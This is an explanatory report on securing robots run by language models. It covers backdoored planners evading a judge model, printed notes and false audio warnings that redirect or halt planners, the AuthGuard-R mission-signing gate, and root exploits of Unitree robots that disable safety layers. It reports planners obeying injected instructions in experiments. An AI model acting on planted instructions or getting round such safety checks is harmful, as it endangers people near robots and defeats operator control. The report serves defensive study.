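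The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves and did not try to find plans that a particular judge would miss. An attacker who controls the planner could search for such plans. The check also depends on the written plan matching the movement. If the plan contains "cut apple" but other compromised software supplies the position of the hand, the judge receives only an ordinary recipe. A vision-language-action model may not produce a written plan.

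### Why the judge must not share the backdoor

PROTEA's judge does not receive the user's request, so the trigger word normally never reaches it. This precaution is useful, but the judge still receives the planner's output. A backdoored planner might copy the trigger into its plan, for example as the name of an object, and a judge with the same backdoor could then approve the plan.

Suppose a judge misses 5% of harmful plans. About one triggered attack in 20 gets through if the judge's errors are unrelated to the planner's backdoor, but all of them get through if the trigger also makes the judge approve everything. A test without the trigger would still show a 5% miss rate, so the operator would have no warning.

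In the attack by Al Nahian and colleagues, the backdoor is in the robot's soft prompt and the central model is clean. A judge could therefore run on the same central model without inheriting this backdoor, as long as it did not load the soft prompt. This would fail if somebody had poisoned the central model. A judge from another supplier, trained on different data, protects against both cases, although two clean models can still overlook the same hazard.

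Research on software agents gives a sense of how much a shared origin matters. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests monitors that require two sources to vouch for an item in an agent's memory before the item gains authority. When attackers compromised two sources with a common origin, they succeeded 67% of the time against a monitor that counted each source separately, but never against one that counted sources with a common origin as one. When they compromised two independent sources, they succeeded 67% of the time against both monitors, so requiring separate origins makes an attack harder but not impossible.

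### The cut at the motion-safety layer

If the judge approves the plan, the robot's controller turns it into movement commands. A typical motion-safety layer checks the positions, speeds and forces in those commands but has no information about what the knife is cutting. Suppose the layer limits the knife tip to 0.5 m/s and 50 N and confines it to a box above the cutting board. Slicing an apple might take 0.2 m/s and 20 N. If someone's hand is on the board, the robot can cut the hand at the same speed and force, within the same box. A correctly working layer would pass every one of those commands.

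The workspace limit protects only people outside the region. *Safely and Autonomously Cutting Meat with a Collaborative Robot Arm* (2024) uses such a limit to keep the gripper and knife above the board, so people nearby can rely on where the blade will be. A person who reaches in to place the next piece of meat loses that protection.

General force limits fail for blades because a blade concentrates force on a small area. A push of 20 N over one square centimetre of skin produces a pressure of 0.2 N/mm². The same push through 50 mm of blade with an edge 0.02 mm wide acts on only 1 mm², so the pressure is 20 N/mm², a hundred times as high.

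The standards do not yet cover contact with edged tools well. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, point out that the injury thresholds in ISO 10218-2:2025, a safety standard for industrial robots, come from blunt impacts. They ran 1,080 collisions between metal tools and pig paws, which stood in for human hands. In glancing collisions where the paw could swing away, an unfinished metal edge caused no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 joules, and a wedge caused none below 2.68 joules. Head-on collisions did damage at less than half the energy of glancing ones.

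These figures would be a poor limit for a kitchen knife. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is

K = m·v²/2

where m is the effective mass behind the tool and v is its speed. With 3 kg at 0.2 m/s, K is 0.06 joules, less than a tenth of the threshold for the unfinished edge. But the thresholds describe a brief collision with an unsharpened tool, whereas a robot that slices keeps pushing a sharp one. Kirschner and colleagues themselves warn that the thresholds apply only to similar contact surfaces, and some cuts occurred even at the lowest speeds and masses they tested.

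### Limits that would catch it

A tool-specific force limit could be far lower for a knife than for a spoon. To enforce it, the layer would need a force sensor at the wrist and a reliable way to tell which tool the gripper holds and which way the edge points. That information should not come from the planner, since a compromised planner could report a knife as a spoon. A tag in the handle that the layer reads itself would be better.

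The layer may also need to determine whether the hand can move away. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the ISO limits are too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged tool hits a trapped body part. A hand that was free to move suffered serious skin injuries only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. A layer that cannot distinguish the two cases has to treat the hand as trapped and keep the robot slow all the time.

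Even then, a force limit alone is not enough, because cutting an apple takes more force than cutting skin. A limit low enough to protect a finger would be too low to cut the apple. The layer would have to allow cutting force only when no hand is near the blade.

It therefore needs to detect hands, including gloved hands and hands partly hidden by the arm or the food. Suppose the knife moves at 0.2 m/s, the layer takes 0.1 s to detect a hand and start braking, and the arm slows at 3 m/s². The knife travels 2.7 cm in the 0.17 s it takes to stop. A hand approaching at 1 m/s covers another 17 cm in that time, so the layer has to start reacting when the hand is about 20 cm away. Stopping at that distance would have prevented the cut in the Binghamton demonstration if the detector had treated the toy as a hand. It would also prevent a person and the robot from working at the same small board.

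As a last resort, the knife itself can carry a sensor. The meat-cutting project built one to detect unexpected contact and tested it while a person cut butter and meat. But the sensor reacts only after the blade has touched something. With a delay of 0.05 s and the same speed and braking as before, the knife moves another 1.7 cm after contact, roughly the thickness of a finger.

### Does a motion-safety layer guard the wrong thing?

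Some people who work on AI safety conclude from cases like this that motion limits address the wrong layer. Engineers have studied collisions and contact forces for decades and have good methods for controlling them. A robot that runs on a language model adds a new problem, because the model chooses the action and often nothing checks that choice. On this view, further work on speed and force limits improves the part of the robot that was already safest.

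The distinction between action safety (staying within physical limits) and decision safety (choosing an action that suits the situation) supports part of this argument. Kim and colleagues describe action safety as relatively well understood and largely covered by control theory. The knife attack consists of actions that are safe under the example's limits, but the decision to attack is terrible. The reverse can happen when a robot sensibly decides to bring someone a glass of water and then drives into their leg. Kim and colleagues add human-centred safety, which concerns whether people can predict and trust the robot over time. A robot that always stops its knife just short of someone's fingers might meet the other two requirements and still be impossible to work with.

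Defenders of motion limits reply that these limits bound the severity of any upstream failure, whatever its cause. Suppose the backdoored planner makes the arm swing the knife at a hand 20 cm away instead of slicing slowly. At 1 m/s, an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg carries 1.5 joules and reaches the hand in 0.2 s. If the layer caps the speed at 0.25 m/s, the energy falls to about 0.09 joules and the person has 0.8 s to pull the hand away. Kim and colleagues also argue that checks on decisions cannot guarantee physical safety while the robot moves, and that explicit low-level limits remain necessary.

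The reply holds for harm that grows with speed or force, but "every upstream failure" is too broad. Detergent in a drink is just as poisonous if the robot pours it slowly, and a speed limit does not make it safer to run a microwave with a metal fork inside. Of the six kinds of harm in HarmPlan, ordinary motion limits would mainly reduce property damage, and only some of it. Slowing a knife also does much less to protect a person who cannot pull away, such as a patient asleep in bed.

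The objection in turn overstates how much of the physical problem engineers have solved. They have good methods for keeping a robot within a given limit, but the experiments on edged tools show that they do not always know what the limit should be. Checking decisions cannot yet replace physical limits, because the best judge in the PROTEA tests missed about one harmful plan in 22, and others missed about half. For a robot that only moves soft parcels at walking pace, checking decisions is probably the better use of further effort. A robot that handles knives near people also needs hand detection and limits for the blade before it starts work.

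## AuthGuard-R: safe motion on an unauthorised mission

A robot can carry out an unauthorised task without hurting anyone. *AuthGuard-R*, by Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava of the National Institute of Technology Warangal, gives the example of a hospital delivery robot. An operator asks it to carry a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30, using the public corridor. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the robot's actions treats the notice as a new order, and the robot takes the medicine to Station 103.

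The robot touches nobody and stays below its speed limit, so nothing triggers a motion-safety layer. The planner cannot determine from the text whether the notice is genuine, out of date or hostile.

Other researchers have measured how often printed notes redirect a planner. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot's table holding fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with one of 20 misleading notes in view. They gave the photographs to three models with an instruction such as to put a fruit in the blue basket. Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. No robot carried out the plans. *CHAI* (2025) used a search program to find effective wording and appearance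 for signs. Its attacks succeeded up to 93% of the time and also redirected a real robotic vehicle.

### Two separate tests for each action

Chepuri and Srivastava define safety and authorisation as separate predicates, tests that return 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let s be the state of the robot and its surroundings, a the proposed action, t the time and M the mission the operator approved.

Safe(s, a) = 1 if action a is safe in state s

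Auth(M, a, s, t) = 1 if mission M permits action a in state s at time t

The robot may execute the action only if both equal 1. In the hospital example, with the stopping distance of 0.525 m at 1.5 m/s calculated in the first section, the two tests can disagree in either direction:

| Proposed action | Safe | Auth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to Station 101 at 1 m/s, corridor clear | 1 | 1 | Execute |
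| Drive to Station 103 at 1 m/s, corridor clear | 1 | 0 | Reject |
| Drive to Station 101 at 1.5 m/s, person 0.5 m ahead | 0 | 1 | Reject |

A plan-level guardrail such as RoboGuard would also allow the trip to Station 103 unless one of its rules covered delivery destinations. Its rules describe what is harmful in general, but the right destination depends on the job.

### The signed mission

AuthGuard-R first turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits such as speed, and an expiry time. A language model may draft these fields, but a conventional program checks their format and the operator must confirm them. If the request is to take a package "to the office" and there are two offices, the operator must choose one.

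The operator then signs the mission with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed the mission and that nobody has changed it since. The planner never has the secret key, so although it can propose Station 103, it cannot produce a valid mission with that destination.

Each time the planner proposes an action, a program converts it into a standard form with fields such as action type, object, destination and speed. The authorisation gate, a program that contains no language model, compares every field with the signed mission. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the gate rejects the action or asks for clarification. Riskier actions, such as entering a restricted room, can also require a supervisor's signature.

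Each field carries a provenance label that records the source of its value, such as the operator, a supervisor, a trusted sensor, the camera, the microphone, a retrieved document or the model itself. The label does not establish that the value is true. Only the operator or a supervisor may set the destination. The camera may report that a door is closed, but text it reads cannot change the destination from Station 101 to Station 103.

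A robot must use some of what it observes, because it needs its camera to find the package. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper on software agents, separates information that fills in a detail of an authorised task from information that expands what the agent may do. The package's position on the desk is the first kind, and a new delivery address is the second.

An attacker can still influence the planner's choices within a broad mission. If the operator has approved two substitute containers, a misleading note could steer the planner to the worse one, and the gate would accept it because both are approved. Narrower missions give the attacker fewer choices, but operators then have to sign more updates when circumstances change.

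The expiry time and a replay check stop someone from reusing an old mission. Without them, a person who had copied yesterday's signed mission could send the robot to collect the same medicine again. Each mission contains a number that the system uses only once, and a registry records whether the mission is active, completed or revoked. The gate rejects completed missions even though their signatures remain valid. But if a technician restores the registry from an old backup, a completed mission may become active again. To prevent this, Chepuri and Srivastava recommend a counter that cannot go backwards or a copy of the record on a trusted remote system.

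### What a signature cannot establish

A valid signature does not show that the mission is sensible. If the operator confirms Station 103 by mistake, AuthGuard-R will enforce the mistake. An authorised operator can also sign a harmful mission on purpose.

Besides the gate, the guarantee also requires the program that builds the mission, the stored keys, the clock, the registry and the state estimate to all be correct and out of the attacker's reach. If the state estimate places the robot at Station 101 when it is at Station 103, the gate may approve a delivery to the wrong place.

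In one of their tests, the researchers intended to let the robot return to its base only when its battery was low, but the encoded mission left out that condition. The gate accepted an unwanted return to base because the mission permitted it. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

The gate also has no control over what happens after it approves an action. AuthGuard-R assumes that nobody can inject commands beyond that point and that the low-level controller is sound. If someone has altered the navigation software, the robot could drive to Station 103 after the gate approves a trip to Station 101.

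A motion-safety layer could catch part of this if it received the mission's permitted regions as position limits. It would then stop the robot at the edge of the approved corridor, but it still could not detect a swapped medicine package. The limits would also change with every mission, so the layer itself would have to verify the signature before loading them.

### What the experiments tested

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorised actions by hand, all chosen to meet the safety gate's rules, along with seven legitimate ones. As expected, the safety gate alone accepted all 11. With the authorisation gate added, the system rejected all 11 and accepted the seven legitimate actions. With only seven legitimate actions tested, the true rate of wrongful rejections could still be as high as about 35%.

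They then tested whether real planners would propose such actions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, authorised missions along with text meant to change those missions, presented as a printed note, camera text or a speech transcript. Half the trials used fixed attack texts that became more forceful over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the same model rewrote the attack after each response.

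| Planner | Attack text | Trials in which the planner followed the change | Resulting actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 |

In total, the planners followed the injected change in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. With the fixed texts, Claude accepted a substituted object in all ten trials that included one but never accepted a changed destination, while Qwen accepted both every time. Neither model ever followed an instruction to switch on a tool or sensor that the mission did not include, so only the handwritten tests checked the gate against that kind of attack.

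Adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones against Qwen, perhaps because a 7-billion-parameter model is not very good at writing attacks. Adaptive attacks changed the destination once against Claude, which the fixed attacks never did.

The 109 rejections are weaker evidence than 109 independent tests would be, because the gate applies fixed rules and ten trials with the same kind of substitution mostly repeat one test. The rejections show that the program compares these fields correctly. The trials hardly test the harder problems of whether operators write accurate missions and whether the standard form describes what the robot will physically do.

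Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary. No robot or simulator carried out the actions, and the gate has not yet run inside a ROS 2 control loop. They also plan to test it with a realistic safety system such as RoboGuard, over long missions that require replanning. A fair test would include genuine changes of destination, because the gate should block the false notice but still accept a newly signed mission for Station 103.

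Even when the gate prevents the package from being redirected, the person who put up the notice may still stop its delivery. If the planner keeps proposing Station 103 and the gate keeps rejecting it, the robot stands in the corridor with the medicine. After 14:30 the mission expires, and the gate will reject the correct delivery too.

### Making a robot stop with false warnings

In security, availability means that a system works when its users need it. *AuthGuard-R* names attacks on availability but does not test any. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies one that needs no jailbreak. The attacker plays or inserts a short false warning, such as an order to stop or a report that a motor is overheating. The robot's speech recognition turns it into text, and the language model stops the robot, as it should if the warning were real.

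The researchers simulated a home robot whose model received a picture of a room, a task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech. The model then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up or stopping. They tested four vision-language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They also tried seven standing instructions, including an ordinary household prompt as the baseline.

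Besides complete stops, they counted disruptions, which include needless calls for human help and turns the robot spends acknowledging the warning instead of working. The table gives the results for the five most effective warnings.

| Standing instruction | Complete stops, average of four models | Any disruption, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.6% | 45–96% |
| Obey only registered voices | 57.8% | 44–100% |
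| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 11–86% |
| Be cautious and ask the operator, but do not stop | 24.2% | 25–100% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 14–100% |
| Ignore all warnings in the audio | 11.7% | 5–98% |
| Require three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 5–87% |

The instruction to obey registered voices did little because the model received only a transcript, which can't be used to recognise a voice. The instruction to ignore audio reduced complete stops for every model, but Qwen then acknowledged the warning in 88% of attacked turns, and often did so without an attack too. Steinberg and Gal report that the attack increased disruption by 31.5 percentage points, although their figures for Qwen's normal behaviour differ between parts of the paper.

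Instructing the models to ignore audio also made the robots less safe, because all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of real hazard warnings. According to the paper, every instruction that reduced successful attacks also reduced responses to real hazards.

This trade-off arises because the model receives identical input for a real and a false warning if both produce the same transcript and the camera shows the same room. It will therefore stop equally often for both, whatever its instructions. Telling them apart requires another source of information. Across all the instructions, false reports of a spill, which a camera can check, caused a stop in only 2.4% of trials, compared with 10.9% for false reports of an overheating motor. A temperature sensor in the motor would let the robot check that warning too.

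Two different false warnings stopped the robot more often than the same warning repeated (90% of trials versus 46% with Qwen). The models seem to treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, even though one loudspeaker could have produced both. Requiring three warnings is therefore a poor defence against someone who can play three, and it would make the robot ignore a person who shouts once.

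Steinberg and Gal tested whether excessive safety training causes the problem by using a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. False warnings stopped this version in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the normal model, so removing the training did not help.

The experiment inserted text directly into the transcript and moved no physical robot, so it does not show how often an attack by loudspeaker would succeed in a noisy warehouse. Steinberg and Gal point out that someone close enough to play a sound could unplug the robot or block its path. The attack is more worrying if it goes through a cloud speech-recognition service, because one intrusion could stop a whole fleet.

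Images can have a similar effect on models that control the robot directly. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) shows that altered images can make vision-language-action models stop acting and ignore later instructions. The attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across three models.

### Why a fail-closed layer does not protect availability

A fail-closed layer refuses to act when it cannot complete a check. This is usually right for preventing harm, but it lets an attacker stop the robot by making a check fail. In AuthGuard-R, disabling either gate stops the robot, because it needs approval from both.

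The motion-safety guarantee does not cover this case, because it only keeps the robot's state x(t) in the safe set. Availability requires that the robot reach a goal G by a deadline T:

x(t) is in G for some t ≤ T

No layer that only blocks or reduces commands can guarantee delivery, because the planner may send no commands at all. A wheeled robot that never leaves its charger still meets the motion-safety guarantee. To guarantee delivery, the system would need a second planner that could complete it.

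More checks also cause more interruptions even when there is no attacker. Suppose a delivery takes 20 actions, and each of two gates wrongly rejects 1% of valid actions. If the errors are independent, the chance that the robot finishes without a wrongful rejection is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Operators would face an interruption on about a third of deliveries, and might begin to sign updates without reading them.

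### When stopping is dangerous

People can exploit a safety stop without any technical skill. Self-driving cars stop when somebody is close, and The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes how people use this to harass passengers. On 9 May 2026, two men reportedly attacked a Waymo robotaxi carrying a passenger in San Francisco (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1599*). The car stayed where it was after one of them grabbed the bumper. Remote staff declined the passenger's request to move it while the men smashed its windows and climbed on it. The passenger said the attack lasted about ten minutes, according to Barmann's summary in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026).

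A minimum distance from people would still let the car move in some situations. If both men are in front of the car and the road behind is clear, it can increase the distance by reversing at walking pace. But once someone has climbed onto the car, any movement could throw them off, and remote staff may be unable to see everyone around the car. Waymo would have to decide in advance when its staff may move a car under attack, and accept some risk to the attackers.

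A stopped vehicle can also endanger people outside it. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers in 2026 that driverless cars had repeatedly blocked ambulances and firefighters. Automated-vehicle engineers therefore distinguish a minimal risk condition, such as a halt at the roadside, from a safe state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that the risk in a minimal risk condition may still exceed the accepted threshold.

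The danger of an emergency stop for a humanoid depends on when it happens. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, estimate the probability that a robot in a given state can reach a stable standing pose without falling or hitting something. They simulated many emergency stops, trained a neural network on the outcomes and tried it on a Unitree G1. If the estimated probability drops too low, their monitor starts the stop early, while the robot can still complete it. An attacker who can trigger stops may wait for a bad moment, such as when the robot is carrying a load past someone. A high average success rate during ordinary work would then overstate how safe the stops are.

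### Limiting the damage from false stops

Steinberg and Gal recommend treating audio as an untrusted input and checking warnings outside the language model, for example by verifying the speaker's voice before transcription. They have not tested these designs. Voice verification would protect the operator's commands, but a visitor who sees a child's hand in the gripper should also be able to stop the robot.

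One compromise is to let an unverified warning pause the robot briefly while separate sensors look for the hazard. If each pause lasts 5 seconds and an attacker plays a warning every 10 seconds, the robot still loses half its working time. A limit of six pauses an hour reduces the loss to 30 seconds an hour, but the robot would then ignore a seventh warning, which may be real. The limit is reasonable only for hazards that the robot's own sensors can detect. If they cannot detect a gas leak, for example, a person has to decide how the robot should respond to a warning about one.

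Some machines need to keep working after a fault. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) calls these fail-operational systems and gives the example of a self-driving car that continues with its remaining sensors after one fails. A spare planner would not help against a false warning if it acted on the same warning.

A delivery robot may not justify that expense, because a person can take over its work. The hospital could set an alarm to sound at 14:15 if the medicine has not reached Station 101, which would leave a nurse 15 minutes to fetch it. An alarm based on progress would also detect a robot that keeps moving or acknowledging messages without getting closer to its destination. The alarm should run on a separate computer, since an intruder on the robot's computer could switch it off.

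## Unitree humanoids: an intruder on the robot's own computer

Hostile prompts, planted triggers and false warnings act on the planner and leave the motion-safety layer in place between the planner and the motors. An intruder who takes over the robot's computer can attack the layer itself. Security researchers have demonstrated such takeovers on robots from Unitree, the Chinese maker of the Go2 and G1. Two of the attacks start over Bluetooth, so the attacker only has to be nearby.

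### UniPwn and UniBLEed

To set up a Unitree robot, its owner sends it a Wi-Fi network's name and password over Bluetooth. In 2025, Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov found that the robot did not check these details for hidden commands and would run them as root, the Linux administrator account, which can change any file and stop any program. The robots encrypted their Bluetooth traffic, but they all used the same key.

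The researchers named the flaw UniPwn and published it on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1 as affected. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds the R1, another humanoid. Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), which registered the flaw, lists the tested firmware in its advisory *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) as Go2 versions up to 1.1.8 and G1 versions up to 1.4.4. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, gives the same upper limits for the B2 and H1 in its *CVE-2025-35027*.

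The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years, and then it stopped replying. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not removed the flaw. Versions above the upper limits in the official record are not necessarily safe, because those limits may only reflect the newest version anyone had tested.

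Unitree has since become easier to work with. It opened a disclosure programme in November 2025, and *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) praises its security staff as prompt and respectful but says there are too few of them.

On 27 August 2026, Laflamme published UniBLEed, a new way to gain root over Bluetooth on the G1 EDU, the G1's education edition. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable. The attacker needed the robot's own key, which suggests that Unitree had by then replaced the shared key on this model. But Unitree's cloud service recovered a robot's key for any Unitree account without checking that the account owned the robot. With the key, the attacker could exploit a programming error in the Wi-Fi setup and run commands as root on the Locomotion PC, the computer that controls the robot's movement.

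Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the Bluetooth route now requires an account bound to the robot or a key the attacker already has. A former employee might have either. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, blocks the attack on the robot itself, although Laflamme has not checked the fix.

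Neither disclosure demonstrated dangerous movement. The example Makris describes only restarts the robot, though that could still make a humanoid fall. Laflamme, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), warns that an intruder could "disable collision detection and other safety checks" on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). The warning is credible even without a demonstration, because an intruder with root access can change any software on the computer.

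### What root access does to the layer

Suppose a motion-safety layer runs as a program on the robot's main computer and limits the robot's speed to 1.0 m/s. An intruder with root access can stop the program, change the limit to 3.0 m/s, or bypass the program by sending commands to the motors by another route.

Two conditions of the layer's guarantee therefore fail together: that every motion command passes through the layer, and that nobody has altered its code or limits. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that a single master program on the G1 supervises 26 background services, including the state estimator. An intruder with root could also replace the estimator and give even an unaltered layer a false position for the robot.

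A changed limit is harder to notice than a stopped program. As with the wrong speed cap in the Sentinel example, the layer keeps running and logs no violation, so somebody has to measure the robot's actual speed to detect the change. A stored fingerprint of the settings does not help if it is on the same computer, because the intruder can replace it too.

The intrusion also invalidates the first section's figure of one dangerous coincidence in a billion hours, which assumed independent faults. If an intruder gains root access once in 100,000 hours of operation and uses it to cause dangerous motion, the rate is at least 10,000 times the calculated one, however well the layer performed in tests.

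### Where to put the layer

Moving the motion-safety layer closer to the motors makes it harder for an intruder to reach, but usually leaves it with less information about the task and the surroundings.

| Placement | What an intruder must still break | What context the layer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Same process as the planner | Nothing, once the planner is compromised | None |
| Separate process on the same computer | The operating system's separation between programs; with root, nothing | The planner's internal data, unless the planner passes them on |
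| Separate computer, between the main computer and the motors | The second computer, for example through its network link, updates or a shared password | Camera images and maps, unless it has its own sensors |
| Motor controller | The controller's firmware or stored limits | People, obstacles and usually the other joints |
| Hard-wired safety circuit | The wiring, switches or sensors, usually by hand | Everything except the signals wired to it |

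A separate process improves protection against a compromised planner that has only an ordinary user's privileges. It would not have helped against UniPwn or UniBLEed, because both attacks gave the intruder root directly.

A separate safety computer helps only if it sits between the compromised computer and the motors. One that a customer adds between their own planner and the G1's Locomotion PC can contain the planner's mistakes, but it can't stop a UniBLEed intruder, who is already on the Locomotion PC. The safety computer also needs its own sensors, because an intruder on the main computer could otherwise report that nobody is nearby.

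Updates can also undo the separation. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes a flaw that let outsiders alter Unitree's firmware updates without the robot rejecting them. If the main computer installs updates on the safety computer, a similar flaw would let an intruder install a safety layer that enforces no limits. The safety computer should verify each update itself or accept one only while somebody holds down a physical switch. openpilot and Sentinel use separate microcontrollers of this kind, but attackers have also written malware for dedicated safety controllers, so separation alone can't rule out intrusion.

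Limits in the motor controllers have a different weakness, since each controller usually has data about only one joint. Take an arm with a shoulder, an elbow and two links of 0.5 m each. If it is stretched out straight and both joints turn the same way, the speed of its tip is

v = 1.0·ω₁ + 0.5·ω₂

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the turn rates of the shoulder and elbow in radians per second. To keep the tip below 0.75 m/s with equal limits on both joints, the designer has to set each limit to 0.5. The arm then cannot exceed 0.5 m/s when only the shoulder moves, although 0.75 m/s would be allowed. A layer with data from both joints could permit the higher speed.

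This problem is more serious for humanoids. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that the G1 has up to 43 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Its balance depends on many joints together, so an intruder could make it fall on someone while every joint stays within its own limits.

A stop button wired to a relay that disconnects the motors has no software for the intruder to alter. But if the relay opens only when the main computer requests it, the intruder can withhold the request. Cutting power also makes a standing humanoid collapse, so the safety-layer placements that are hardest to attack are poorly suited to keeping it upright. Keeping it upright requires a separate computer with its own balance sensors and a backup controller.

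For a wheeled robot, a designer can combine placements more easily. A layer on the main computer might limit the speed to 0.3 m/s near people, while the motor controllers enforce a limit of 1.0 m/s everywhere. A 41 kg robot has a kinetic energy of 1.8 joules at 0.3 m/s and 20.5 joules at 1.0 m/s. An intruder who disables the layer on the main computer can still make the robot hit someone with 20.5 joules, but not with the 82 joules it would have at 2 m/s.

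### What authenticated messages add

A robot's programs also need to verify who sent a command. Unitree's robots, like many ROS 2 robots, use a messaging system called DDS. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* states that several versions of the Go2's firmware had no authentication or authorisation for DDS, and Laflamme and a colleague used this gap to gain root. Unitree will probably leave the gap open in the education edition because its buyers presumably rely on open messaging to write their own programs.

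The G1 EDU had a related flaw. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an attacker on the same network could send messages to the robot's internal DDS system without logging in, and could combine this with other weaknesses to gain root access.

With authenticated messaging, the sender and receiver share a secret key k. The sender gives each message m a number n and calculates a short tag:

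T = MAC(k, n, m)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output, the tag, nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The receiver recalculates the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ or if n is not higher than the last number it accepted. If an attacker on the Wi-Fi network changes a speed from 0.5 to 5 m/s, the receiver discards the command because the tag no longer matches. It also discards a valid command that the attacker recorded and sent again later, because the number is too low. The attacker can still jam the connection, so the robot also needs a watchdog.

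None of this stops an intruder with root access to the authorised sender's computer, who can read the key and calculate a correct tag for any command. A security chip that never releases the key prevents the intruder from copying it and using it later from another computer, but the intruder can still have the chip tag commands for as long as the access lasts.

A receiver that only checks tags will therefore accept a 5 m/s command from a compromised planner, so the motion-safety layer must also check the speed. Authentication still prevents outsiders from sending the layer new limits or a false state estimate, provided the computer that normally sends those data has not been compromised.

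Valid credentials can also permit too much. Every connected Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate for Amazon's cloud. A researcher found that a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. The certificate was valid, but the cloud should have let it control only one vacuum. The company fixed the permissions in its cloud in July 2026.

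### How typical the Unitree case is

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) wrote the widest survey of the field, *SoK*. They selected 89 studies from 530 search results and identified 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences, which they sorted into seven layers: physical parts, sensing, data processing, middleware (the messaging between programs), decision-making, applications and social interaction.

About a third of the studies deal with middleware such as ROS and DDS, so they cover weaknesses like the Go2's open messaging well. Only a few examine attacks that cross from one layer to another, as UniPwn did when an error in Wi-Fi setup gave the attacker access to the software that moves the robot. The individual weaknesses in Unitree's robots are therefore familiar, but researchers had seldom studied how such weaknesses can lead to control of the whole machine.

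Surve and colleagues also scored three humanoids by comparing their defences with the 39 attacks, giving more weight to greater risks. The G1 EDU, SoftBank's Pepper and Agility Robotics' Digit scored between 39.9% and 79.5%. Such a score can help find missing defences, but it is not the probability that a robot will withstand an attack. An intruder with root can switch off several defences at once, even if each counts separately towards the score.

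The survey was published before UniPwn and notes that no major, publicly documented attack had targeted humanoids. Mayoral-Vilches objects that most of the survey's evidence concerns isolated weaknesses, such as blinding a camera, and that hands-on work often finds flaws that no model predicted. UniPwn supports this objection, but the survey's recommendation of hard limits at the control level still fits this case, as long as those limits run where the intruder cannot change them.

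The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database in December 2026 that covers robots more broadly. Of the database's 255 robot-specific records, 167 describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 have a confirmed fix. One recent case involves the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it and trigger its emergency stop, and the public advisory lists no solution.

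These counts cover only the flaws that people have looked for and found. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable, so the number of known flaws does not show that they are less secure than other robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics. But in their comparison they credit it with having no hardcoded secrets, which contradicts the shared keys they report in the same paper.

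### Spread from robot to robot

Both Bluetooth attacks are wormable (a compromised robot can attack the next one without human help). Laflamme tested this with two G1 robots in one room, so there is no measurement of how far an infection would spread in a warehouse. Bluetooth's short range also limits the attacks less because an infected robot can walk closer to its targets. AHA! describes a scenario in which an attacker captures a robot during a hostage situation or a bomb disposal and walks it towards other robots.

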